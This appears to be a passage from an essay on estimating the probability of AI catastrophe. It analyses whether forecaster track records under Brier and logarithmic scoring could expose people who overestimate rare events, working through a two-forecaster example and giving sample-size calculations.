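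Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios reports that he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". That describes most of the estimates in circulation, including his own and the reassuring ones. It doesn't make them worthless, since an experienced doctor's gut feeling about a patient can be good evidence. But doctors can learn from seeing which of their patients recover, and people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have no comparable outcomes to learn from.

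### Whether a track record could expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose guesses about rare events to trust, because the usual scoring rules hardly penalise people who overestimate such events. They imagine two forecasters, here called Fay and Gus. Fay always gives an event's true probability. Gus does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, how many forecasts would it take for Fay to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring Gus?

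There are two common rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Under the Brier rule, when an event's true probability *p* is below Gus's floor *c*, Fay's average advantage is (*c* − *p*)². Adding this up over all values of *p* from 0 to *c* gives an advantage per question of

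*d* = *c*³/3

With *c* at 0.01, that is about 0.00000033. The same calculation for the logarithmic score gives roughly *c*²/4, or 0.000025. The scores also vary by luck, and if *V* is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one question, the number of questions needed is approximately

*N* = 1.645² × *V*/*d*²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor got about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. They were after orders of magnitude and dropped constants such as the 1/4. They also assumed that Fay and Gus forecast different events, which makes *V* large because one of them may simply draw harder questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on the 99 percent of events above Gus's floor, and nearly all of the luck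 cancels out.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fay's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance, different events | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed, different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance, same events | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed, same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

Asking both forecasters the same questions, as tournaments normally do, therefore cuts the number by a factor of about 20,000 for the logarithmic score and over 20 million for the Brier score. Overestimates of rare events are detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

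They are still undetectable in practice. The tournament had 172 questions and took three years to settle 38 of them. Of 108,000 questions, only about 1,080 would concern events with a probability below 1 percent, and about 5 of those events would happen. The assessment of Gus would depend on those five or so events, which are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, so the number of questions needed is probably somewhat higher.

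An organiser could save time by asking only about events rarer than Gus's floor, but would have to know in advance which events those are. Under the logarithmic score, the organiser would need about 10.8/*c* such questions, where *c* is the floor. That is 1,080 questions for a floor of 1 percent, 108,000 for 1 in 10,000, and about 11 million for one in a million, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030. The questions would also have to be independent and resemble extinction closely enough for skill at forecasting one to carry over to the other.

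Underestimates are much easier to catch than overestimates. Suppose a forecaster gives one in a million to events that really have a 1 percent chance. After 300 such questions, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one event has happened, and the logarithmic score penalizes that miss heavily. The score rewards a forecaster who is unsure of the true figure for reporting the average of the range, which is also the right number to use in deciding what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor infer instead that such a forecaster will report the high end.

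Scoring forecasts works better when the events are common enough for some to happen soon. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.
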